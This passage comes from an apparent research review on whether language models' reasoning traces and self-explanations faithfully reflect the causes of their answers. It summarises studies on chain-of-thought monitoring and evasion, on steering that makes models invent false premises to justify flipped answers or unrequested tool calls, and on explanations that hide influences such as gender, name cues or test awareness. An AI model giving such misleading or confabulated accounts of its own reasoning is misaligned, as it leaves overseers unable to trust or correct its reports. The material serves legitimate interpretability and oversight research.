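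A signal can predict an answer without causing it, so Cox and colleagues tested for a causal effect. They took questions that the models had answered correctly and added a multiple of *w* to the internal state throughout the response, to push the model towards the wrong answer. This often flipped the answer. In every model and task, it was more effective than an equally large push in a random direction at right angles to *w*, and the difference was especially large in the two biggest models.

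The flipped models still wrote reasoning. One supported its new answer to a question about sport by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation, meaning that a premise is false but the conclusion follows. Another model correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then concluded that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible, which does not follow. An attentive reader would catch the contradiction about the limes, but someone who knew nothing about football might accept the argument about Messi.

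Many of the flipped traces were worse than either example because they combined both faults. In a sample of 200 that GPT-5-mini classified, 108 contained confabulations and a conclusion that did not follow. Another 47 were only confabulations, and 40 had true premises but a conclusion that did not follow. Traces with both faults became more common as the push grew stronger, which suggests that a hard push partly damages the model's ability to reason.

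The experiment has other limits. The push continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have affected the answer directly as well as through the reasoning. On anachronisms, where prediction was nearly perfect, swapping in a misleading trace changed 52 to 78 per cent of the answers, so an early answer can still be overturned. When Cox and colleagues tried GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length, prediction was much weaker on every task except anachronisms, and pushing had barely more effect than a random push.

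Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They studied the choice between calling a software tool and replying in words, which agents often face. Before the models wrote any reasoning, the AUC was above 0.9 for both models on both test sets. The strongest pushes flipped between 11 and 79 per cent of decisions, depending on the model, the test set and the direction. With Qwen3-4B, these pushes flipped more decisions when the model reasoned first than when it did not.

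In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Normally the model explained that it couldn't play music. After the push, it reasoned that the user perhaps wanted the volume tool, and it set the volume to 100. On one test set, two judge models agreed on how to classify 58 of the cases in which a push made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of these, the reasoning justified the call with invented facts, settings or wishes.

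A trace like this is written before the action but after the influence that decided it. It can still reduce surprise, because someone who reads about the volume change in time can stop the call. But the reader would be wrong to use the stated reason to predict how the model will handle the next request. These experiments show that models can write reasons for a decision that had a different cause, but not how often they do so in ordinary use, where nobody alters their internal state.

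### When the model needs its written steps

These results come largely from questions that a model can answer without reasoning. For a longer calculation, the model has to write steps in the trace, where a reader can see them. Emmons and colleagues made this argument in a 2025 paper, *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, which distinguishes reasoning that works out an answer from reasoning that only justifies one.

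Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested the idea on 11 models with hard science questions. A simple hint gave a wrong answer directly, while a complex hint encoded it as an arithmetic problem. For example, one complex hint set A = 0, B = 1 and so on, and gave the answer as (X + D) mod 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the total is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4 and points to C.

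When a simple hint pointed to a wrong option, models chose that option without mentioning the hint 3 to 38 percentage points more often than they chose it with no hint. GPT-5.5 had the largest increase. With complex hints, the increase was at most 5 points. When models used a complex hint, they worked it out in the reasoning trace.

Dhoot and Hao add that models may have ignored the complex hints because they could not solve them or were less inclined to follow them. What a model can do silently also changes as models improve. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could multiply multi-digit numbers without writing any steps, while most of the other models could not. Even when a model could have worked out a hint silently, it usually did so in its written reasoning, though training could change this tendency. In every combination of model and task, the trace left out the hint in fewer than 30 per cent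 of the cases where the model followed it.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tracked two models through their reasoning to compare easier and harder questions. At each point, a small classifier predicted the final answer from the model's internal state, while a separate model tried to judge from the text alone whether the first had settled on an answer. The researchers then compared how fast the two methods became more accurate as the reasoning went on. A difference near zero means that accuracy from the text rose about as fast as accuracy from the internal state.

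For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on exam questions that mostly test recall and 0.012 on graduate-level science questions. For GPT-OSS 120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so this model's text lagged even on hard questions. When DeepSeek-R1 answered a question about the term "New World Order", the classifier was over 90 per cent confident from the start, but the model wrote in its trace that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. In a question about the programming language Python, however, the classifier's prediction changed at about the point where the model noted a difference between versions in its trace.

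A single trace can also contain both reasoning that helps to produce the answer and reasoning that doesn't. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that models often settle on a stable answer in a single step, well before the trace ends, and that the later steps leave its probability unchanged. These later steps therefore did not help to produce the answer, though the earlier ones may have. By stopping the reasoning at the step where the answer settled, the researchers shortened traces by up to 55 per cent with little loss of accuracy.

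Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, created models whose reasoning they knew to be post-hoc. They added the correct answer to each question, in the form "The answer is" followed by a number, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write out the usual reasoning anyway. They used these models to check a measure called Necessity. If *p* is the probability of the answer with the trace and *q* is its probability without one,

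Necessity = (log *p* − log *q*) / −(log *p* + log *q*).

The score is 0.96 if *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.01, and 0 if the two are equal. It can mislead when both probabilities are high. If *p* is 0.99 and *q* is 0.9, the score is 0.83, although the model would nearly always give that answer without the trace. Liu and colleagues compare each trained model with its starting point instead of relying on a single score, and they report that this identified the post-hoc models.

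### When a trace is a post-hoc explanation printed early

A trace that omits an influence may still be accurate in what it includes. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) takes traces that failed a hint test and replaces each one with three dots. If the model's answer then changes, the reasoning affected the answer even though it never mentioned the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model towards option B, and a calculation in the trace might then confirm it. The trace would be incomplete, but the calculation would still have affected the answer. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), the research group METR asks whether traces contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. METR suggests treating a trace as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning, rather than as an account of how the model reached its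 answer.

The influence of an early answer also varies. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured how strongly a small model favoured each option when it answered common-sense questions directly. The stronger its initial preference, the more often its reasoning supported the same option, and the less it explained why the others were wrong. When the preference was weak, the final answer depended more on the quality of the reasoning. These are correlations, but they fit the results from cutting traces and from harder questions.

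If the answer was predictable before the trace began and the model would have given it whatever the trace contained, the trace is in effect a post-hoc explanation, even though it comes before the answer. Predictability alone is not enough, since misleading traces changed many of the highly predictable answers about anachronisms. When both conditions hold, the trace can still be true, like the account of the driver who braked by reflex, but coming first does not make it more trustworthy than an explanation written afterwards.

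## Predicting a model's next answer from its explanations

An explanation can omit some of the factors behind an answer and still help a reader predict the model's next answer. If a model that assesses loan applications always cites income, a reader may be able to predict most of its decisions from income alone, even if the model also uses postcodes without mentioning them. Tests of counterfactual simulatability measure this help by asking a reader to predict the model's answer to an altered question.

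*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) proposed two measures of counterfactual simulatability for language models, generality and precision. A reader uses the model's explanation of one answer to infer its answer to an altered question, or decides that the explanation doesn't give enough information to tell. An explanation is general if it supports inferences about many new questions, and precise if those inferences match the model's answers. For example, a model might explain that copper conducts electricity because all metals do. This explanation is fairly general because it also covers lead and mercury, but it is precise only if the model says that those metals conduct too.

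Chen et al. found that explanations from GPT-4 and other leading models of the time had low precision. More plausible explanations were not more precise, so training a model to write explanations that people approve of may not make the model easier to predict.

Earlier studies tested predictions only with an explanation present. But a reader can often guess a model's next answer from its previous one alone, so more recent studies measure the simulatability gain, which is how much the explanation improves the accuracy of predictions.

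### Altered yes-or-no questions

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) directly compares reasoning traces with post-hoc explanations. It uses StrategyQA, a set of 2,780 yes-or-no questions that depend on unstated facts, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B each explained their answers in two ways, by reasoning step by step before answering and by justifying the answer afterwards.

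Hong and Roth obtained altered questions in seven ways. Each of the three models wrote a set of follow-up questions, and the other four sets followed fixed recipes. One recipe replaced a key term with a related one, so that a cheetah raced a sports car instead of a car. Another changed a quantity, for example from "all birds" to "some birds". A third added a relevant fact. The last changed a condition so that the answer should reverse. For instance, a question about whether Mount Fuji would stick out of the Sea of Japan was changed to make the sea 4,000 metres higher.

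In the first phase, the predictor saw the original question, the model's answer and the altered question. In the second phase, it also saw the explanation. Two AI judges made most of the predictions. The weaker judge's accuracy (GPT-3.5 Turbo) rose by an average of 30.2 percentage points with traces and 31.5 with post-hoc explanations. The stronger judge, GPT-4.1, gained 14.9 and 15.6 points.

These gains are large partly because Hong and Roth counted it as a wrong prediction when a judge declined to guess. For example, they tested the weaker judge with and without GPT-4's traces on follow-up questions that GPT-4 wrote. Without the traces, the judge guessed on 56.6 per cent of the questions and was right in 84.3 per cent of those guesses, so its overall accuracy was 0.566 × 0.843, or about 48 per cent. With the traces, it guessed on 91.4 per cent and was right in 88.2 per cent of its guesses,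 which gives about 81 per cent. If it had guessed that often but no more accurately than before, it would still have reached 77 per cent. Most of the gain therefore came from guessing more often, on questions where a random guess would be right half the time.

The difference between traces and post-hoc explanations is also too small to rely on, because some of the underlying figures are inconsistent. In one set of post-hoc results, the weaker judge is reported to have guessed on 33.2 per cent of all questions but answered 35.8 per cent of all questions correctly, which is impossible. The safest reading is that neither order had a clear advantage.

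Explanations made the judges less likely to assume a model would repeat its previous answer, especially when that answer had been wrong. On GPT-4's own follow-up questions, the weaker judge expected GPT-4 to repeat a wrong answer 22.4 percentage points less often after reading its traces and 30.4 points less often after reading its post-hoc explanations. This matters because a model that changes its answer is more likely to surprise a reader than one that repeats it.

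### People gained more confidence than accuracy

Hong and Roth also asked 28 student volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers. The volunteers had to choose yes or no every time, so an explanation could not raise their score just by making them more willing to guess. Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, or about 14 more correct predictions in 700. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

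With explanations, the volunteers felt much surer of what the model would do but were hardly any better at predicting it. Even the small improvement may have come from seeing the questions twice, first without explanations and then with them, since no comparison group saw them twice without explanations. Hong and Roth also pooled the results for traces and post-hoc explanations, so the human results do not show which was more useful.

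People did worst on the questions with a reversed condition. They predicted 36 per cent of GPT-4's answers correctly without an explanation and 40 per cent with one, both worse than tossing a coin. They did better on questions with an added fact, where accuracy rose from 76 per cent without an explanation to 82 per cent with one, the largest gain for any question type.

The AI judges' yes-or-no predictions agreed with these volunteers' predictions only about 60 per cent of the time on the questions that both attempted, with or without explanations. The large gains for AI judges are therefore weak evidence that explanations help people as much.

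The volunteers' comments give some idea of when explanations helped. One volunteer read an explanation that mentioned programmes providing free or cheaper school lunches to eligible students, and inferred that the model would not consider lunch guaranteed for most students. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a helpful explanation, one that states a criterion the model also applies to the next question.

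Another explanation was that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 if all the conditions were right. The follow-up question changed the conditions, and the volunteer could not tell whether the model would still give the same answer. A third explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer inferred from this that the model would answer that police officers are in danger. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer and could turn a correct guess into a wrong one.

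### A larger test with real records

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven data sets. Six data sets contained descriptions of people, and the models had to decide, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to resign. The two descriptions in each pair differed in at most two details, such as age and cholesterol level. The seventh data set contained dilemmas for self-driving cars with failed brakes.

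Mayne and colleagues used existing records because invented changes can produce impossible cases. Changing only a patient's age, for instance, could produce a record of a woman in her thirties who went through menopause after 40. If a change is too large, the explanation may not contain what a reader needs to predict the new answer. Suppose a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. To predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, a reader must also know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

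Five AI models acted as predictors, first without and then with the explanation. Mayne and colleagues then calculated the normalised simulatability gain, which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved. If *A* is the predictors' accuracy with the explanation and *B* is their accuracy without it,

normalised gain = (*A* − *B*) / (1 − *B*).

For Qwen 3 32B, accuracy rose from 71.18 to 81.44 per cent, a gain of 10.26 percentage points. The largest possible gain was 28.82 points, so the normalised gain is 10.26 / 28.82, or about 35.6 per cent. In 1,000 predictions, errors would fall from about 288 to 186.

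Normalising prevents a high starting accuracy from hiding a useful explanation. In the earlier example of the office assistant, accuracy rose only from 95 to 97 per cent, but the normalised gain is 0.02 / 0.05, or 40 per cent. This equals the share of surprises that the reader foresaw, but only because the reader raised no false alarms.

The following table gives percentages for six of the models. An explanation counts as highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it.

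| Model explaining itself | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 35.6 | 7.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 | 7.8 |

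Explanations from all 18 models helped on average, with normalised gains between 11.0 and 36.5 per cent. Those from very small models helped least, but beyond a modest size, bigger models' explanations were not consistently more helpful.

Part of the gain came from fewer false alarms. Without explanations, Qwen 3 32B predicted a change in 38.8 per cent of the cases where the answer stayed the same. With explanations, this fell to 20.4 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash, a better predictor, went from 17.2 to 11.8 per cent. Overall accuracy combines two different abilities, avoiding false alarms and foreseeing real changes. The two strongest predictors gained only about 5 percentage points from the explanations, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three, because they made fewer mistakes to begin with.

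Some errors were unavoidable because the models sometimes gave different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues asked Qwen 3 32B the altered questions many times and calculated that a predictor that knew the model's most common answer to each would achieve a normalised gain of 77.8 per cent, more than twice the gain from the explanations. Most of the remaining errors therefore came from consistent behaviour, and better explanations or better readers might have prevented them.

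### Explanations that pointed the wrong way

In one dilemma, a self-driving car could go straight on and hit a barrier, killing four men inside it, or swerve and kill four women who were crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that staying on course is generally better than swerving into a crossing. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices after appealing to a principle against taking action that harms others.

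Anyone who believed either explanation would have predicted the second choice wrongly, because the models' second choices contradicted their stated principle. In both versions, they chose the outcome in which the men died. This shows that the principle didn't determine their choices, although one pair of questions can't establish that gender did.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation when it estimated incomes from the 1994 US census. It predicted that a white, never-married female executive earned more than $50,000, and its explanation relied mainly on her occupation, without mentioning her race or marital status. When the description changed to a Black, divorced woman in the same job, it predicted that she earned $50,000 or less.

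Across all the income questions, however, changes in education and occupation made highly misleading explanations more common, while changes in race, sex or age did not. Mayne and colleagues interpret this more as a sign that models struggle to describe how they use the most relevant facts than as an attempt to conceal social bias.

About 6 to 15 per cent of the models' explanations were highly misleading, though some predictors given these explanations would have been wrong without them. The benefit of explanations also depended heavily on the subject. The normalised gain averaged 42.8 per cent for diabetes questions and 6.0 per cent for the driving dilemmas. On the dilemmas, explanations from Gemma 3 12B made predictions much worse, with a normalised gain of −30.4 per cent.

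Explanations improved prediction by 11.9 percentage points when the models reported high confidence and by 4.5 points when they reported low confidence. But on the questions with known answers, the models were right less often at high confidence (57.3 per cent) than at low confidence (67.8 per cent), which they rarely reported. Stated confidence might therefore help a reader predict a model's next answer, but it would be a bad guide to whether the current one is right.

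### Does a model know more about itself?

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, even one from another model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the normalised gain was 35.9 per cent with their own explanations and 31.7 per cent with the replacements. For the other four families, the difference was between 1.7 and 3.0 percentage points.

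Models' own explanations were consistently better, so they seem to contain information that an outsider lacks. One pair of answers illustrates what that information might be. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave her job, but GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised that she had joined recently, while Claude's emphasised her low pay and junior post given her age and education. When her record was changed to show more years at the company and a higher degree, GPT-5.2 changed its prediction and Claude did not. All five predictors predicted both responses correctly when they saw each model's own explanation, but got both wrong when they saw the other model's.

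Explanations from other model families still gave predictors between 88 and 95 per cent of the benefit, so most of what helped them was available to a model that had seen only the question and the answer. A company could get most of this benefit by having a separate model explain each answer without access to the reasoning trace. But such an explanation would miss the cases where the first model has an unusual reason for its answer.

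### Raw traces against explanations in the response

For the Qwen 3 models, whose complete traces are available, Mayne and colleagues used three of the five predictors to compare the raw trace with the explanation that the model included in its response. The response explanations were consistently better for predicting the models' behaviour. This counts against the assumption that the raw trace is the most informative text to show a reader who wants to predict the next answer.

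The comparison doesn't cleanly test explaining before an answer against explaining after it. The models wrote a reasoning trace before the explanation in their response, so the explanation could draw on the trace. The researchers also randomly varied whether the explanation came before or after the answer, and they do not report results separately for each order. Even when the explanation came first, the model may already have settled on an answer by the end of the trace.

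One of the two reasons Mayne and colleagues suggest for the result is length. The traces averaged 722 words and the response explanations 135, so a predictor had to find the useful parts in a much longer text. This is plausible but would need a separate test, for instance with traces cut to 135 words. Their other data on length do not settle the question. Among the commercial models, longer reasoning had almost no relation to how much the explanation helped, but the predictor in that analysis read the explanation without the trace.

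The other suggested reason is that only the response, not the trace, had to name the important features. The instructions told the model to explain how different pieces of information had influenced its decision and to list the most important factors. In the main experiment, the predictors saw that list along with the explanation. A reader who knows that a model gave most weight to blood pressure has a good idea of how to predict its answer for a record in which the blood pressure has changed. A trace may mention blood pressure several times without stating how much it mattered.

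This second reason seems strong, because a list of decisive factors is close to what scores well on the test. The advantage may therefore come from asking a better question rather than from writing the explanation later. To separate the two effects, researchers could ask for the same list at the start of the trace, or remove the list from the response.

Other results suggest that reasoning beforehand adds little to an explanation's predictive value, at least on these tasks. The Gemma 3 models do not write a separate trace, yet Gemma 3 4B's explanations had the highest normalised gain of all 18 models. When Mayne and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 reasoned, from none to a high setting, Claude's explanations became slightly more useful, while any change for GPT-5.2 was within the margin of error. Reasoning hardly improved the accuracy of their answers either. Claude's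 accuracy was 56.4 per cent without reasoning and 55.0 per cent with the most. The models can probably make these decisions without written steps, as with the short common-sense questions that Siegel and colleagues used, so traces may be more informative about harder problems.

### A study in which traces were much better

Results from June 2026 point in the opposite direction. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared traces and post-hoc explanations with statements of which parts of the input most influenced the answer. They used 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about encyclopedia passages that don't always contain the answer. Both questions in a pair were about the same passage. GPT-5 mini was given a model's answer to the first question and had to predict the model's answer to the second.

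They scored each piece of the passage with a version of SHAP adapted to text-generating models to find the most influential parts. They then inserted the top sentence or word into a fixed template such as "The model mainly relies on", or had GPT-4o mini rewrite the evidence more fluently. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often the prediction exactly matched the model's answer.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
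|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Most influential sentence, quoted | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Influential evidence, rewritten by GPT-4o mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

The traces here were short, averaging 31 to 36 words, but longer than the post-hoc explanations, which averaged 21 to 26. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5 mini as the predictor of Llama 3's answers, traces still gave the largest gain, 17.9 points, compared with 1.6 for post-hoc explanations.

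The gap may simply reflect what the explanations reveal about the passage, rather than greater insight into the model. The predictor's instructions include the two questions, the model's first answer and the explanation, but not the passage, so any explanation that quotes or describes the passage gives the predictor facts it needs to answer the second question. In one example, the second question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, GPT-5 mini predicted a date in 1890. From the trace, it learned that the passage mentions an Office of Western Medicine but no Eastern one, and it correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. Someone who had read the passage could have predicted this without the trace.

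Several other results fit this explanation. Quoting a sentence from the passage helped a lot, but a fluent paraphrase of the evidence helped very little. Even a randomly chosen sentence raised accuracy for Llama 3 by about 4.5 points, though the influential sentence raised it far more. Traces written by other models were nearly as useful as a model's own. For Llama 3, its own traces gave a gain of 24.0 points, compared with 22.8 for Qwen's and 19.0 for Mistral's. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the benefit came from information about the task, with a smaller part specific to the model.

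They also ran a test that is less vulnerable to this problem. They trained a small model to imitate each larger model's answers, with or without also training it on the larger model's explanations, and then tested it on new questions with the passage but no explanation. Llama 3's traces improved the imitation by 15.3 points, compared with 0.5 for its post-hoc explanations. For Mistral, post-hoc explanations were slightly better, at 4.3 points against 3.3. Training on traces can therefore improve imitation on new questions, but not always more than training on post-hoc explanations does.

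A predictor without the passage is still a reasonable stand-in for some users. People often ask a model about a long contract or a folder of files because they do not want to read it all. A trace that includes what the model found in those files could help them anticipate its next answer, even if it shows nothing unusual about how the model decides. The January and June results are then less contradictory than they seem, since the January study used questions about general knowledge that the predictor shared, while the June study used questions about a text the predictor could not see.

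### Training traces to be more predictive

Developers could also train models to write traces that make their answers easier to predict. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did this by rewarding a trace if a second model could use it to predict the first model's answer to a related question. If a trace failed, the first model tried to rewrite it until the prediction succeeded, and the successful version became a training example. The researchers chose related questions on which the two models disagreed, so the second model would often be wrong if it assumed that the first would agree with it.

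On these questions, training improved prediction accuracy by only about 2 percentage points. It improved accuracy by 35 points on questions with planted hints, such as a professor's supposed opinion, where the predictor had to work out whether the hint had changed the answer. But the benefit did not carry over to hints that argued against an option instead of for it. Training seems to have taught the models to report a particular kind of influence much better than to reveal how they would answer new questions in general.

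### From altered questions to real surprises

Most of these tests offer two possible answers and tell the predictor exactly which question comes next. This makes scoring easy but removes much of what makes behaviour surprising. A predictor who sees that a patient's blood pressure has changed knows to ask whether blood pressure affects the model's answer. But when a software agent alters a database while fixing a slow web page, its user may never have considered the database.

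The benefit also shrinks as the new case becomes less like the old one. When Mayne and colleagues allowed up to five details to differ, explanations from Qwen 3 32B helped less than when they allowed one. When they replaced the records with written questions about social stereotypes, the normalised gain was 9.4 per cent for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9 per cent for Gemma 3 27B. If this pattern holds, explanations will help least with the unfamiliar cases that are most likely to surprise users. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) investigated model behaviour outside such prepared data sets and found that explanations from models without special training did not improve prediction.

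## Explaining unexpected behaviour found in real conversations

Researchers who plant a hint or change a patient's age already know what might alter the model's answer, but someone whose AI assistant has just done something strange does not. *Would this change your answer?*, by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues at Anthropic and its fellowship programme, addresses this second situation. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), searches ordinary conversations for behaviour that a reader would not expect, then edits the prompts to find what caused it.

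### How CHIVE finds a surprise and tests its cause

CHIVE has four steps: sample, screen, investigate and verify. To sample, it runs a model 30 times on each prompt. About nine in ten prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, and the rest involve system instructions or software tools. The main evaluations started from 4,714 prompts.

To screen behaviours, Claude Opus 4.6 reads each prompt with all its responses and rates how unexpected the behaviour is from 1 to 5. CHIVE keeps behaviours that score at least 3 and occur in at least 30 per cent of responses. Opus also writes a yes-or-no question to check whether a single response shows the behaviour. The question stays the same so that all later counts measure the same behaviour.

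An agent investigates the behaviour by editing the prompt, collecting another 30 responses and checking how often the behaviour now occurs. It usually runs 10 to 15 of these experiments, some to confirm a suspected cause and others to rule out alternatives. A judge model then rates how well the experiments support the agent's explanation on a scale of 1 to 10, and the evaluation keeps only investigations with an average score of at least 8.

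Karvonen and colleagues rely on the measured effects of the edits rather than on the surviving explanations, many of which are probably incomplete or partly wrong. An edit counts as changing the behaviour if the percentage of responses that show it differs by at least 50 percentage points between the original and edited prompts, and as not changing it if the difference is at most 15 points. The evaluation excludes edits that fall in between, which reduces the risk that chance decides the result.

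### A function with misleading names

In one conversation, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script that contained the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds the result down and adds min. For randomNum(10, 2), the first two steps give a whole number from 0 to 9, so the function returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9.

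Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the two parameters "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, Gemma misstated it in only 1 of 30. The table shows this edit and several others, with the verdict each would receive under CHIVE's thresholds.

| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the wrong range (%) | Did the behaviour change? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | |
| Rename max and min to a and b | 3 | Yes |
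| Rename only max, to a | 17 | Yes |
| Rename only min, to offset | 7 | Yes |
| Rename them to upper and lower | 57 | Unclear |
| Ask the model to look for bugs | 43 | Unclear |
| Add a comment explaining what max and min do | 73 | No |
| Remove the rest of the script | 93 | No |

The mistake seems to come from the pair of names, which suggest the limits of a range. According to the agent's report, Gemma usually did the arithmetic correctly and then gave a range that contradicted it. Someone who read the correct steps first would have expected 2 to 11 and been surprised by the answer.

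To be useful in advance, an explanation needed to show that Gemma was taking the range from the names instead of the arithmetic. A reader could then have distrusted the range and predicted that neutral names would fix it. To predict that a comment would barely help, the reader also needed to know how strongly the names influenced the model. Even an accurate description of what the function does includes neither fact.

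### When the model reasons first

In the main experiments, Karvonen and colleagues ran every model without reasoning to keep conditions the same, because some of the models could not produce reasoning traces. An appendix describes a separate run in which Qwen3-8B could write up to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning before responding to the same WildChat prompts.

A predictor model then read each conversation, including the reasoning trace, and estimated the probability that a given edit would change the behaviour. Its AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.87, compared with 0.81 in the evaluation without reasoning. Karvonen and colleagues think the visible reasoning plausibly helped. But the two evaluations covered different behaviours, and those in the evaluation with reasoning may have been easier to predict. The paper gives no score for the same behaviours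 with the trace hidden. On the 65 per cent of cases where the predictor was least sure, its AUC was 0.78.

The appendix also describes two cases in which the trace did not reveal the cause. In one, a user listed 14 television shows and asked for a short story about two of them. Qwen3-8B chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and the reason stated in its trace was that the show "was a big hit, so that's a good one". The show was first on the list, and when the agent moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

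In the other case, a user wanted a timeline of an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was the world's first fascist dictator. In 29 of 30 responses, the model wrote about the peace-seeking Wilson of real history. When the agent replaced his name with a fictional one, this happened in only 3 of 30. The model's knowledge of the real president had apparently overridden the request. In 27 of the 30 traces, the model planned the timeline's geopolitics without mentioning how it would portray Wilson. In the other three, it described him as neutral, as if this were a fact, and did not mention that the user had asked for a fascist dictator.

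Anyone who read the trace about the television shows would have known which show the model would pick, even though the stated reason was a poor guide to what it would pick from a reordered list. Most of the Wilson traces, by contrast, would have given no warning. At best, the three that described him as neutral might have prompted someone to stop the model and repeat the instruction.

Karvonen and colleagues report that many behaviours remained hard to explain even with the trace visible, but they leave a systematic study to later work. The examples show that such cases occur in ordinary conversations, but not how common they are.

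### Explanations drawn from the model's internal state

A post-hoc explanation can also come from a tool that reads the model's internal state. Karvonen and colleagues tested three kinds. An activation oracle answers questions about the internal state, a natural-language autoencoder describes it in prose, and a sparse autoencoder breaks it into labelled features. The predictor could use one of these tools up to five times before judging whether an edit would change Gemma's behaviour. The table gives the AUC for three predictors.

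| What the predictor used | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and the two autoencoders made Gemini's much worse. The tools did not help with the reasoning model either. Their output usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. The natural-language descriptions explicitly identified the cause for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

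The natural-language descriptions sometimes led Opus to the wrong conclusion. In one conversation about the goals that streamers set, Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions were about famous streamers, and xQc is one, so Opus concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, Opus had leaned towards the right answer.

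Samuel Marks, one of the paper's authors, writes in a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* (2026), a forum post about the work, that he considers the test fair and thinks less of the tools because of it. But he expects them to be most useful where researchers cannot easily edit the prompt to find the cause, for instance when a model behaves well only because it has recognised that it is being tested, without saying so.

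### Training models to explain themselves afterwards

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's results to train Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. They continued the model's own conversation with a question about what it had just done. In prediction training, the model learned to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular edit would change its behaviour. In explanation training, it learned to write a report describing the causes and the experiments that supported them.

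Prediction training worked fairly well, even on planted hints, which were not in the training data. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered that removing the user's opinion would change its moral judgement. Afterwards, it gave that answer in 82 per cent of the cases where the judgement did change and 9 per cent of those where it did not. On new CHIVE cases, both trained models were about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8, which had no special training and read the same conversations. But a yes-or-no answer helps only a user who already suspects the cause, and anyone able to run the model could test the edit directly.

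An open explanation could reveal a cause that nobody had considered, but here the results were much weaker. Five reader models, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, predicted the effects of edits with and without the explanations. Before the explaining models were trained, their explanations did not help. After training, the explanations helped the weakest readers but misled the strongest. The trained models confidently described specific edits that would change their behaviour, but they were often wrong. Strong readers could already predict well from the conversation alone, so believing a wrong explanation was more likely to make their predictions worse.

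Explanations did help in the tests by Mayne and colleagues. Karvonen and colleagues suggest this may be because those models were classifying structured records, while CHIVE searches for odd behaviour in open-ended conversations.

Training can also make a model report an influence whether or not it was real. After explanation training, Qwen3-8B attributed its moral judgement to the user's opinion in 84 per cent of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 82 per cent of those where it had not. Such an admission therefore gives a user almost no information about whether the opinion mattered, however honest it may seem.

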